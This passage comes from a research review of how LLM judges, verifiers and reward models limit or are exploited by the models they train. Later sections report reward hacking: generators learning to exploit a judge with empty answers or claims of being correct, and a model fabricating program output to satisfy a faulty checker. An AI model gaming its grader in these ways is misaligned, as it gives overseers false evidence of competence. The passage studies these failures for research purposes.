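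On standard language tasks, GPT-4 recovered about half the gap when it was trained on labels from a model of roughly GPT-2's ability. An extra training term that encouraged GPT-4 to be confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels, raised this to nearly 80 per cent. On the task closest to grading, where GPT-4 had to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, as a reward model does, ordinary fine-tuning recovered only about a tenth of the gap.

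Burns and colleagues give two reasons why the language results may be too optimistic. GPT-4's pretraining text probably included people doing similar tasks, so the weak labels may only have shown it which existing ability to use. And a future model may imitate human errors more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's.

Goel and colleagues (2025), who proposed the CAPA measure of shared errors, found that much of the gain from weak-to-strong training depends on the teacher and student knowing different things. A weak teacher whose training resembles the student's may therefore help less. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that the student often performs worse than its teacher when the data differ from the teacher's training data.

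Reinforcement learning requires less of a teacher, because the student produces the answers and the teacher only scores them. This is how GPT-4o could train Simonds and colleagues' generator to outscore GPT-4o itself on the integration exam. A small model can also help a larger one by criticising its work. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) had verifiers of different sizes criticise an 8-billion-parameter model's attempts at hard mathematics problems. The model solved 26.4 per cent of the problems with a specially trained 4-billion-parameter verifier and 27.4 per cent with an 8-billion-parameter verifier trained the same way. Without that training, the small verifier's criticism helped no more than the model's own.

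### Judges that learned from their own verdicts

The simplest way to update a grader is to use the generator as the grader, so that both change together. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. Llama 2 70B wrote several answers to each prompt and scored each out of five. DPO then trained the model to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest, and the updated model wrote and scored the answers in the next round.

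The model trained on human-written answers and human rankings only before the first round. Its agreement with people's rankings of held-out answers rose from 78.7 to 81.7 per cent over the rounds, so the judge improved slightly with the generator. However, Yuan and colleagues ran only three rounds, and Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) point out in *J-Zero* that training on a judge's own verdicts can reinforce its biases.

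*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) added direct training in judging. The model chose the better of two of its own verdicts, then trained on these choices as well as on its answers. This training adds no new information about which verdicts are right. Llama 3 8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 22.9 to 39.4 per cent. A GPT-4 model chose the winners, so the check was independent of the trained judge but not of preferences that language models share.

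For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), human experts marked written proofs, and DeepSeek trained a verifier to reproduce the marks and list the flaws in each proof. A verifier can give the right mark while listing a flaw that doesn't exist, so DeepSeek also trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on experts' assessments of the flaws the verifier listed. DeepSeek then trained the generator on the verifier's marks and gave it extra reward for judging its own proofs accurately.

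As the generator's proofs became harder to mark, DeepSeek had the verifier examine each one many times. It kept a low mark only if a second check confirmed enough of the criticisms, and it trained the verifier on the resulting labels. In the last rounds, this procedure replaced human marking. Using a lot of computation per problem, the final model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university mathematics competition. The score is strong evidence that the system as a whole works well, but without a matching run using a fixed verifier, we can't tell how much updating the verifier helped.

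Wu and Raghunathan tried a simpler version of the method, with GPT-5.2 in place of DeepSeek's meta-verifier, and saw little effect. This is weak evidence against the original method because GPT-5.2 was not trained on experts' assessments.

### A verifier that learns from a copy with the solution

Wu and Raghunathan get their outside information from reference solutions. In their set-up, the generator attempts a problem, and the verifier either accepts the attempt or rejects it with a written criticism. After a rejection, the generator tries again, for up to 20 rounds.

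A model often misses the flaw in a plausible solution but can find it when given a correct solution for comparison. A copy of the model that has "£60 × 0.8 = £48" in front of it can easily see that an attempt took the second 20 per cent off £50. Self-trained verification uses such a copy as the teacher. The ordinary verifier writes a criticism without seeing the correct solution, and training moves the probabilities of its words towards the teacher's. A second reward encourages correct verdicts. After training, the verifier works without reference solutions, as Zhou's commit-first judge did, but unlike that judge it doesn't have to produce its own answer first.

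The claim about self-improvement comes from the next step. Wu and Raghunathan took a generator that ordinary reinforcement learning with an answer key no longer improved, and trained it further with the verifier's criticism between attempts. The verifier stayed fixed, and the reward was still whether the final answer matched the key. They then tested the generator's first attempt at new problems, with no criticism at all:

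| Test problems | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model failed all 32 attempts | 10.7% | 14.7% |
| Untrained model succeeded in under a fifth of attempts | 36.7% | 47.7% |

The second row shows a relative gain of 30 per cent. The same number of extra steps of ordinary reinforcement learning brought no improvement. Practising with criticism therefore taught the generator something it could still use when it received no criticism.

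About four-fifths of this gain came from the practice of revising and didn't require the trained verifier. Over both groups of problems, first-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7 to 31.2 per cent with the trained verifier's criticism, and to 29.8 per cent when the generator criticised itself. The trained verifier made more difference when it was also available during the test. After 20 rounds of revision, accuracy was 43.3 per cent with it and 39.4 per cent with self-criticism.

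An answer key supplied the reward throughout, so the original plateau was the generator's limit, and changing the training recipe raised it. This is possibly because criticism turns some failed attempts into successes, so more groups contain both right and wrong answers to learn from, but Wu and Raghunathan don't test this explanation. They also ran only one round of the procedure, so it is unclear whether a better generator would then train a better verifier.

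### A judge that learns to spot the generator's answers

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called Reinforced Adversarial Learning, in which the judge supplies the whole reward and learns throughout the run. The judge is given a question with either a reference answer or one from the generator, and learns to tell which it is. The generator's reward is the probability the judge assigns to its answer being a reference answer.

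A little algebra shows why such a judge can get rid of its own blind spots. With equal numbers of both kinds of answer, the best possible judge gives answer y the probability

r(y) / (r(y) + g(y))

where r is the share of reference answers that are y, and g is the share of the generator's. Suppose the reference answer for the coat is always £48, and the generator says £48 in 30 per cent of samples and £50 in half. The ideal judge gives £48 a probability of 1/1.3, or 0.77, and gives £50 zero. If an actual judge mistakenly favours £50, the generator will produce it more often. Each £50 then becomes another training example labelled "generated", which lowers its score. A fixed judge would go on rewarding it.

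The outside information is one reference answer per training question. For tasks with a single right answer, this amounts to an answer key. Bou and colleagues started with such tasks so that they could score the generator on held-out questions with an exact checker that was never used for the reward. All the models came from the Qwen3 family.

| Task | Exact checker as reward | Smaller judge | Larger judge |
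|---|---|---|---|
| Four-digit multiplication | 93.8% | 86.1% (0.6B) | 94.9% (4B) |
| Countdown puzzles in code | 85.8% | 71.8% (1.7B) | 87.8% (32B) |
| Chemical formula from molecular structure | 67.9% | 77.3% (8B) | 81.6% (32B) |

Within each task, only the size of the judge varied, while the generator and training settings stayed the same. Larger judges improved results by 4 to 16 points, which is fairly direct evidence that a grader can limit its generator. On Countdown, results plateaued or declined with some of the smaller judges.

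The evidence that a judge can beat an exact checker is weaker. Bou and colleagues trained with the judge for longer than with the checker and reported each run's best held-out score. On the first two tasks, the larger judge's lead is also within the margins of error. Its lead on chemistry is bigger and may come from partial credit, because the judge can score a nearly correct formula above a hopeless one, while the exact checker gives both zero. But training the generator directly on the reference answers reached 94.5 per cent on this task, well above the score from training with either reward.

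They also compared the learning judge with a fixed one on writing abstracts for research papers. All the reference abstracts were biomedical, but the generator's instructions didn't say so. The fixed judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, was given the subject and a real abstract for comparison. The reward it gave rose steadily, but 125 of the generator's last 128 abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters. With the learning judge, nearly all the abstracts became biomedical, and their variety fell at first and then recovered. The judges also used different models and forms of reward, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of updating the judge.

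The last task was to write an abstract for a US medical research grant, given only its title. Biomedical researchers shown a real abstract and a generated one mistook the generated one for the real one 55 per cent of the time, up from 44 per cent before training. A panel of five language models made that mistake only 35 per cent of the time. These figures measure resemblance, which is a poor guide to truth here because the trained model had no results to report and must have invented the preliminary findings its abstracts cite.

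### J-Zero: a judge trained without labels

Chu and colleagues say that J-Zero needs no outside data. One copy of a base model, the Challenger, writes difficult tasks, and another, the Solver, answers them. A separate judge scores the answers. After each round the judge trains on pairs of answers for which the method assumes it knows the better one:

- The Solver's answer should beat the Challenger's, because only the Solver has trained to answer well.
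- An answer assembled from solved subtasks should beat one that the Solver wrote in a single attempt.

These labels don't depend on the judge's own scores, so a biased judge can't simply reinforce its own bias. But the labels are only assumed to be right on average. If the Solver and the Challenger both answer that the coat costs £50, the judge learns nothing about percentages from the first kind of pair, and if only the Challenger correctly answers £48, the label is wrong.

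Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the answers in each pair, and excluded ties. In the first round, its choices matched 87.9 per cent of the labels of the first kind but only 21.1 per cent of the second. Since the judge trained on equal numbers of both, only about 55 per cent of the judge's training labels matched Opus's choices. Agreement on the second kind first passed 50 per cent in the fourth round and later reached 70 to 80 per cent. Agreement on the first kind fell to about 66 per cent as the tasks became harder.

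The fairest test of the updates is the comparison with a frozen judge. The scores are for a Solver with 4 billion parameters:

| Benchmarks | Untrained | Frozen judge | Updated judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with checkable answers | 44.9 | 52.7 | 54.4 |
| Open-ended tasks | 9.6 | 16.4 | 20.8 |

The frozen judge accounts for about 80 per cent of the gain on checkable tasks and 60 per cent on open-ended ones. That judge was Skywork-Reward-V2, a published reward model trained on a large collection of preferences curated by people and models, so J-Zero had a good deal of outside information from the start. The two rival methods in the study had no such reward model, so J-Zero's lead over them is weak evidence about the value of updating a judge.

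Chu and colleagues think the frozen judge fell behind after three rounds because the Solver had reached the limit of what the judge could evaluate. Another of their results fits this explanation poorly. A smaller judge should normally set a lower limit, but the overall score was higher with a frozen 3-billion-parameter judge (35.8) than with a frozen 8-billion-parameter one (34.5).

Qwen3.6-27B, from the same family as the Solver, graded some of the open-ended benchmarks and Gemma 4 31B graded the rest, so part of the larger gain on these benchmarks could reflect shared preferences. The gain on checkable tasks is more reliable but small. Chu and colleagues also used the benchmark averages to decide when to stop training, so the test questions had some influence on the result. The Solver improved for all ten rounds, but these totaled only 150 updates, far fewer than He and colleagues' most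 stable runs trained on majority votes took to collapse.

Some independent evidence suggests that the judge improved. On RM-Bench, a set of answer pairs for testing reward models, its accuracy rose from 92.6 to 94.0 per cent. Most of the improvement came on pairs where the better answer had the plainer style, so style seems to influence the judge less than before. With a Llama Solver, however, the complete method raised the open-ended score by only 0.4 points over the untrained model.

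### RecurSE: a judge that must know when to stop

Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *RECURSE*, train a judge to grade itself. (They are a different group from the Liu and colleagues who compared reasoning judges.) The judge assesses an answer against a rubric, explains its reasoning, and gives a yes or no verdict on each criterion. A copy of the judge scores this assessment from 0 to 4, and that score is the reward. The copy gets the judge's new weights after every training step. The reward is calculated without using the correct verdicts.

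In an early version, the copy also gave its assessment as yes-or-no verdicts. Training that made the judge output yes more often had the same effect on the copy, and the reward rose from 0.47 to 0.70 with almost no change in accuracy. Switching the copy to a single numerical score removed this shortcut, and accuracy rose by about 6 points over the same period.

The reward still doesn't show when to stop. For that, Liu and colleagues use 100 prompts with verdicts checked by people, and calculate

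V = (A + 2(1 − e)) / 3

where A is the judge's accuracy and e is the copy's average scoring error as a fraction of the scale. The error counts double because training compares two scores, and both may be wrong. For Qwen3.5-9B, V peaked at 0.742 at step 130 of 200. The table shows what happened to the judge before and after that point.

| Test | Untrained | Step 130 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the 100 monitoring prompts | 60.8% | 73.7% | 75.9% |
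| Agreement with physicians (HealthBench) | 82.5% | 85.9% | 82.9% |
| Choosing the better of two answers (RubricBench) | 76.0% | 79.1% | 77.8% |
| Correlation with human ratings of summaries | 0.422 | 0.441 | 0.345 |
| Accuracy on professional tasks (ProfBench) | 73.1% | 74.7% | 71.5% |

By step 200, the judge had lost most of its gain on medical answers and was worse than the untrained model on summaries and professional tasks. Its accuracy on the monitoring prompts was still rising, so a developer who tracked only that accuracy would have trained for too long. V detected the problem because the copy's scoring error had grown from 1.03 to 1.32 points.

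A hundred prompts are barely enough for this purpose. The reported figures put V at about 0.70 at step 200, within the 95 per cent confidence interval for step 130 (0.685 to 0.797). On a Gemma model, accuracy alone picked the same stopping point as V, so the evidence that V is a better guide than accuracy comes from one run.

The human verdicts gave the judge very little information, since choosing one of 20 saved versions conveys at most log₂ 20, or 4.3, bits. The judge's gains must therefore have come mostly from better use of what it already knew, which the closed-loop information argument allows, and from rubrics and sample answers written by other models. The verdicts mainly kept the developers from losing those gains through further training.

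Liu and colleagues' results give mixed support to their claim that updating the copy is essential. With a frozen copy, the judge's best results were practically the same as with the updated one on HealthBench (85.0 per cent) and summaries (a correlation of 0.442), but worse on RubricBench (76.5 per cent). A separate 27-billion-parameter checker did better than the updated copy on RubricBench and summaries but much worse on HealthBench. The frozen copy's clearest disadvantage was that HealthBench accuracy fell to 76.0 per cent by the end of training.

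### Waiting for the outcome

A grader can use information that the model doesn't have when it answers, such as how an event turned out. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B to estimate the probability of events such as election results and company decisions. The model saw only news published before a cut-off date, and the reward depended on what happened afterwards. All the events took place after the model's pretraining data ended and before this training began.

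If the model gives an event probability p, its reward is log p if the event happens and log(1 − p) if it doesn't. When the true chance is q, the average reward is

q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)

This is highest when p equals q, so the model can't gain by exaggerating its confidence.

The grading still uses a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to determine from later news whether each event happened. It isn't given the prediction, so the generator can't influence its decision. Turtel and colleagues treat its mistakes as noise, but the mistakes could be systematic. If it tended to label unreported events as not having happened, the generator could learn to predict news coverage instead of events.

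Training on 5,120 questions lowered the model's Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 on 293 questions that people wrote for Metaculus, a forecasting site. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model without this training, scored 0.211.

The starting point was poor, however. Answering 50 per cent every time gives a Brier score of 0.25 and a logarithmic score of −0.693, and the untrained model's logarithmic score was slightly worse, at −0.721. Some of the improvement probably came from reduced overconfidence, since the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies halved. A useful comparison would be a forecaster that always gives the overall share of events that happen. If that share were 30 per cent, its Brier score would be 0.21, as good as the larger model's.

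### What users notice and judges miss

User complaints about an answer are another kind of outside information. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested whether complaints help a model to correct itself. They planted errors in good answers, for instance by reversing cause and effect or deleting an essential detail, and asked models to revise them with or without a simulated complaint. Qwen3-8B fixed 78 per cent of the errors with the complaint and 43 per cent without. Gemini 3 Flash, a stronger model, fixed 96 per cent with the complaint and 86 per cent without.

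With complaints from real conversations, the rates were 53 and 26 per cent for Qwen, and 89 and 70 per cent for Gemini. These figures are less reliable because the automated scoring agreed only weakly with human annotation on these complaints (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for planted errors).

More important for model-based grading, a judge that couldn't see the complaint often failed to prefer the corrected answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took cases where only the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem, and showed Gemini 3.1 Pro that revision alongside the one made without the complaint. For planted errors, it preferred the corrected answer 81 per cent of the time when Qwen had written the revisions, but only 55 per cent when Gemini 3 Flash had. For real complaints, the figures were 54 and 34 per cent. Ties counted as failures, so the judge didn't necessarily prefer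 the uncorrected answer in the remaining cases.

Judges were also weaker on errors they couldn't fix without help. Gemini 3 Flash picked Qwen's corrected answer 88 per cent of the time when Gemini had fixed the error without help, and 72 per cent of the time when it had needed the complaint. We would expect this if a model's blind spots affect both its writing and its judging, although the second group of errors may just have been harder for any model.

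Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested revisions but did not train a model on the complaints. Their results still suggest that a developer who uses complaints to improve answers, then lets an ordinary judge choose which answers to train on, may discard many of the corrections. Showing the judge the complaint might prevent this, but users can be wrong, and many of their complaints reflect personal taste. An automated filter classed only 48 per cent of the real complaints as relevant to everyone who might ask the same question.

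For each method, the table lists the source of outside information and the best evidence of improvement on a check other than the method's own grader.

| Method | Outside information | Evidence on an independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | True labels only for measurement; the student relies on its own pretraining | About half the gap recovered on language tasks, a tenth on predicting preferences |
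| Self-Rewarding | Human answers and rankings before the first round | Agreement with human rankings up 3 points |
| Meta-Rewarding | No new correct verdicts for training the judge | Higher win rate, with GPT-4 as the judge |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Experts' marks and assessments of criticisms | High competition scores, but no comparison with a fixed verifier |
| Self-trained verification, Wu and Raghunathan | Reference solutions for the verifier, an answer key for the generator | First-attempt accuracy up from 23.7% to 31.2% |
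| Reinforced Adversarial Learning, Bou and colleagues | Reference answers | Larger judges better by 4 to 16 points under an exact checker |
| J-Zero, Chu and colleagues | Preference data behind the first judge; benchmarks used for stopping | 1.7 points better than a frozen judge on checkable tasks |
| RecurSE, Liu and colleagues | 100 human-checked prompts used for stopping | Agreement with physicians up 3.4 points |
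| Future-as-Label, Turtel and colleagues | Later events | Brier score down from 0.247 to 0.179 on Metaculus |
| User feedback, Don-Yehiya and colleagues | Users' complaints | Qwen3-8B fixed 78% of planted errors instead of 43%; no training |

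## Which experiments would tell a limit of the generator from a limit of the grader?

A flat accuracy curve doesn't show why accuracy stopped improving. Simonds and colleagues suspected that their judge had stalled their integration run, but they had no matching run with an exact checker to confirm it.

Such a plateau has three possible explanations. The generator may have reached its own limit, the grader may be too weak, or the grader may be fairly accurate in general but share the generator's errors. The remedies are, respectively, a new training recipe, a better grader, and a grader with a different origin.

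### Five changes to a stalled run

The table shows what each explanation predicts if a developer makes one change at the plateau and keeps training. A copy of the run should continue with the old grader for the same number of steps, to check whether extra training alone changes the accuracy.

| Change at the plateau | Generator at its ceiling | Grader too weak | Grader shares errors |
|---|---|---|---|
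| Switch to gold reward | No gain | Gain | Gain |
| Unrelated grader of equal accuracy | No gain | Little change | Gain |
| Random errors at the same rates | No gain | Gain, if the old errors followed a pattern | Gain |
| Larger grader | No gain | Gain | Smaller gain, if it learned from the same data |
| Training on correct solutions | Gain beyond what gold reward achieves | Gain, but gold reward does as well | Gain, but gold reward does as well |

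One test is to replace the grader with a gold reward, such as an answer key, and continue training. If accuracy rises, the grader was holding the generator back. If it doesn't, the generator may have reached its ceiling, or training with the old grader may have done lasting damage. Suppose the right price for a coat is £48, but the old grader favoured £50, and training with it left the generator answering £48 only once in 1,000 tries. The answer key would then rarely have a correct answer to reward, even though the original generator could easily have learned the right price from it. Repeating the gold-reward training from the original generator would reveal such damage.

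No published run seems to make this switch at a plateau. The nearest evidence comes from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums of decimal numbers and planted errors in the program that checked them. When the program also accepted answers close to the right one, accuracy rose and then levelled off below what training with an exact program achieved. By about step 50 the faulty program accepted nearly every wrong answer, which left almost no differences in reward to learn from. Using the exact program at just one step in ten turned the plateau into a slower climb.

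The damage was harder to prevent when the planted error taught a bad habit. A grading program that accepted any answer containing the word "python" led the model to write code it couldn't run and make up the output, and accuracy fell almost to zero. Exact checks at one step in ten only slowed this collapse, while checks at every second step prevented it. All these runs used exact checks from the beginning, so they don't show whether a generator can recover once it is stuck.

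Replacing the grader's errors with random ones tests whether the pattern of those errors matters. Egashira and colleagues found that moderate random errors slowed training but hardly changed its final level. If a run stalls because the grader keeps making the same mistakes, random errors at the same rates should let it improve further, whether or not the generator shares those mistakes. Those rates have to be measured at the start of training. A grader that begins by accepting 95 per cent of right answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones may accept nearly everything by the plateau, and random errors at those later rates would leave almost no training signal.

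A larger grader should help if the old one was weak. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026), a preprint from a company laboratory, three OpenAI models judged a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's solutions to hard mathematics problems without seeing the correct answers. GPT-4o-mini accepted 42 per cent of the wrong solutions, while the stronger GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini accepted between 5 and 9 per cent. But GPT-4.1 also rejected 46 per cent of all solutions when only 39 per cent were wrong, so a stronger grader may introduce a new problem by rejecting correct solutions.

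A grader's weakness also depends on the generator. On GSM8K, GPT-4o-mini accepted 12 per cent of the wrong answers from a generator with 0.5 billion parameters and 55 per cent of those from one with 14 billion. Rajput and colleagues think this is because stronger generators make subtler mistakes. Another possible explanation is that a stronger generator's errors are more like GPT-4o-mini's own. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds, as Goel and colleagues did, that accurate models tend to make the same errors.

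This tendency makes it harder to swap in an unrelated grader of equal accuracy, the most informative change in the table. Only that change clearly distinguishes a weak grader from one that shares the generator's errors. On one leaderboard's questions, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. Retraining the old grader with a new random seed doesn't produce an unrelated one either. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 between the errors of two judges that differed only in their training seed, and an average of 0.24 between different models.

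Graders of equal accuracy can also lead to different results for reasons unrelated to their origin. Egashira and colleagues changed the program that accepted answers close to the right one so that it accepted only those that were too high, or only those that were too low. The new program made fewer errors at the start, but training with it ended in a worse result, apparently because it pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate. A change in results after one swap of graders is therefore only weak evidence of shared errors.

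The result is also ambiguous if swapping the grader changes nothing. *DRT* (2026), a study of reasoning about images and video, repeated the same 200-step training with four different judges and got average accuracies between 66.7 and 67.5 per cent. It concludes that the choice of judge matters little once judges reason well enough. The judges had reference reasoning to compare against, which may have made them almost interchangeable, but a generator that had reached its limit would have produced the same result.

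Training the model on correct solutions tests whether it can perform better than it does when trained with a gold reward. If it can, the earlier limit came from the training recipe rather than the model's capacity. Wu and Raghunathan exceeded a limit of this kind without using solutions, by giving the generator criticism between attempts.

### Twelve pairings and an answer key

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) is the closest existing test of these predictions. Wang trained two Qwen2.5 generators, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K problems. Eight judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters supplied the rewards, in 12 generator-judge pairings. The judges saw the problem and the generator's solution but not the correct answer, and they gave a verdict without reasoning first. Each pairing had two to four runs of at least 150 steps.

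Across the 12 pairings, average accuracy on 200 held-out problems rose by at most 0.037, even when taking the best of 20 to 25 measurements during training. Meanwhile, the judges accepted a growing share of the held-out answers in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded this. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, for example, went from accepting 57 per cent of the smaller generator's answers to accepting 91 per cent.

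Wang then repeated the recipe with the correct answers as the reward, using two runs per generator and 500 held-out problems. The 1.5-billion-parameter generator gained 0.054 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.013 to 0.096). Since this generator could improve under the same recipe, the judges caused its plateau when they supplied the reward.

The interval supports this conclusion less directly than it seems to, because it compares the generator with its starting point, not with the versions that the judges trained. The largest measured gains were 0.055 with the answer key and 0.037 with a judge, which are too close to tell apart on 200 problems. The difference was clearer by step 150, when accuracy was 0.65 with the answer key and between 0.43 and 0.61 with the judges.

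Grading with the answer key also brought no detectable gain for the 0.5-billion-parameter generator (0.022, with an interval from −0.015 to 0.059). Its failure to improve therefore can't be attributed to the judges, although the interval allows for a gain of almost 6 points and longer training might have helped. A bad grader may still greatly reduce the accuracy of a generator that would gain little from a perfect one. Under the smallest OLMo judge, this generator's accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.02, while under the answer key it was still 0.32 at step 150.

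The conclusion also depends on how we measure accuracy. Wang's figures use greedy decoding. On sampled answers to the training problems, the larger generator's accuracy rose from 0.50 to a peak of 0.72 with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, and from 0.52 to 0.75 with the answer key. By that measure, the judge was almost as good as the answer key. Checks at step 50 showed that the early rise under several judges was mostly sharpening, meaning that the model's samples moved closer to its greedy answers. The same happened under the answer key.

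### Better judges, shallower hacking

Wang measured each judge's skill on the untrained generator's answers by its AUC, which is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. The depth of hacking is how far the false-positive rate moved from its starting value towards 100 per cent:

depth = (later false-positive rate − starting rate) / (1 − starting rate)

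For the smaller generator and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the rate rose from 16 to 47 per cent, about 37 per cent of the way to 100.

Hacking tended to be shallower with judges that had a higher AUC. The rank correlation across the 12 pairings was −0.69 (interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within each family, the larger judge was also more resistant to hacking, but judges of the same size differed considerably between families.

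The data also allow a rough version of the swap between graders of equal accuracy. Three of the judges in this table had nearly the same AUC with the 0.5-billion-parameter generator, which started at an accuracy of 0.33:

| Judge | AUC | Depth of hacking | Accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.21 |
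| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge ranked between the Llama and OLMo judges, though it should have done worst of the three if errors shared within a family were the main problem. The most skilled judge did best even though it belonged to the generator's own family. This comparison suggests that skill mattered more than family, but it can't rule out an effect of shared errors, since the judges also differ in size and the generator had little to gain from any reward.

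Wang mainly wanted to know whether how soon a judge is hacked depends on the judge's own skill or on its lead over the generator. In one comparison planned in advance, the judge with the larger lead was hacked 3.5 times sooner, and a second comparison pointed the same way. Both results are evidence against the lead being the deciding factor. But across all 12 pairings, Wang could not formally separate the effects of lead and skill.

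The study tested small models on one kind of problem, with one prompt and no KL penalty. Wang acknowledges that the intervals for the correlations are too narrow because the pairings share generators and judges. A manual check of 300 answers found that automatic scoring had misread 17, mostly under the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge. An AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, ran all the computations and wrote the manuscript under Wang's direction, and Wang checked the results. In the study's favour, the rule for judging the answer-key runs was fixed before they began, and the prediction that the larger generator would show no gain was wrong.

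### Planting errors to see whether training finds them

An experimenter who knows a grader's errors in advance can watch whether training exploits them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, designed such a test around judges that compare an answer with the correct one. These judges sometimes accept answers with no mathematics in them at all, such as stray punctuation or a bare claim to be correct. The procedure had five steps:

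1. Measure how often a judge accepts each of 14 kinds of empty answer.
2. Fine-tune a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on its own correct solutions, with empty answers in place of some of them. Each kind makes up 0.3, 1.2 or 4 per cent of the examples, and the doses rotate across three versions of the model.
3. Sample from the model to see how often it now produces each kind.
4. Record a prediction of which kind training will exploit first.
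5. Train with the judge as the only reward, while an exact checker monitors the answers.

The prediction rests on what Lyu and colleagues call exposure, the expected number of rewards that a flaw collects in one training step of 256 answers:

exposure = 256 × share of answers with the flaw × share of those that the judge accepts

Suppose the generator produces one kind of empty answer 3 per cent of the time, and the judge accepts 60 per cent of those answers. That kind has an exposure of 4.6. Suppose the generator produces a second kind only 1 per cent of the time, and the judge accepts 90 per cent of those. The second kind has an exposure of 2.3. Training should find the first kind sooner, even though the judge accepts a larger share of the second.

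Training led the model to exploit a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first flaw to take hold had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but it had the highest acceptance rate in only six and was the one the generator produced most often in only two. In four further runs, the judge's rules blocked one flaw, and the predictions were right in three. In another six, the model had learned only two flaws, chosen so that the one with higher exposure was either accepted at a lower rate or produced less often, and the predictions were right in all six.

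Exploitation also depended on problem difficulty. It occurred in 12 of the 21 runs that trained a seeded model on hard problems, and in none of the runs that trained one on easy problems. On a hard problem, an accepted empty answer may be the only rewarded answer in its group, so it received about 2.6 times the advantage it would have had on an easy problem.

Exposure helps explain why shared errors could be so harmful. Suppose the generator's answer for the coat is £50 in half its samples and £46 in a twentieth, both wrong. In a batch of 256 samples, a grader that wrongly accepts only £50 will reward 128 mistakes, while one that wrongly accepts only £46 will reward about 13. Yet both graders would have a false-positive rate of 50 per cent on a test with equal numbers of the two mistakes. Shared training data could increase exposure by making the generator more likely to produce a mistake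 and the grader more likely to accept it.

Lyu and colleagues did not test that possibility, because their planted flaws came from fine-tuning the generator rather than from an origin it shared with the judge. Before fine-tuning, only 19 of the model's 174,760 answers contained any of these flaws, and the three control runs without planted flaws showed no exploitation. The flaws were also much cruder than a misconception about percentages. The predictions cover only which flaw takes hold first, and in several runs that flaw was later replaced by one the judge accepted more readily.

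### The missing experiment

None of these studies controls what the generator and the grader learned in pretraining. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) comes closest to varying a grader's origin. Its student models, with 1 and 1.7 billion parameters, wrote lists of invented syllables or numbers. A judge model with a preference for a particular animal scored the lists, but the students never saw the animal's name. When the judge was a copy of the student's base model, the student's preferences moved towards the judge's animal in 17 of 46 valid combinations of model, task and animals. The shifts were small, roughly 7 per cent in the relative likelihood of two animals' names.

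Kim and Choi detected no such transfer from judges in another model family. This suggests that a grader's relation to the generator can affect what training transfers to the generator. But a judge that is a copy of the student shares both its weights and its data, so the experiment can't separate the effect of shared weights from that of shared data. It also didn't measure whether the students became better or worse at answering questions.

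A direct test would start with pretraining. No published study seems to have run one, although a developer may have done so privately. It could work as follows:

1. Write a body of text about an invented country, with rules for its taxes, prices and units. Every model reads the same general text. Models of type A also read text that usually states one set of rules wrongly, and models of type B read text that usually states a different set wrongly.
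2. Pretrain two models of each type from different random starting weights. One becomes a generator and the other a grader, so that a related pair shares data but not weights.
3. Teach the graders to give verdicts on questions that involve none of the false rules, and adjust them until they are equally accurate.
4. Train each generator under each grader, and also under an answer key.
5. Score the results on held-out questions with known answers, separately for the rules that A got wrong, those that B got wrong and the rest.

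The falsehoods should be rules that apply to many questions, because Yue and Vance found that a grader's errors about single facts hardly affected answers to new questions. The text should also state the true rule occasionally, or the generator might never produce a right answer to reward. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) shows how to adjust how often a model gives a target answer, by fine-tuning it towards or away from that answer before reinforcement learning begins. The same method could make both generators start with the same rate of right answers.

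The graders should be equally accurate on an equal mix of answers from both generators. If the experimenter measures accuracy only on generator A's answers, grader A will look worse because it accepts A's mistakes, and correcting for that would remove part of the effect under study. Wang's AUC has this problem because it uses each generator's own answers.

Crossing the two types guards against a leftover difference in skill. Suppose the final accuracies are these:

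| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Generator A | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Generator B | 0.70 | 0.65 |

Each generator does better with the grader of the other type, whereas both would do better with grader B if it were simply the better grader. The average is 0.63 for related pairs and 0.70 for unrelated pairs. Any constant advantage of one grader or generator cancels out of this difference.

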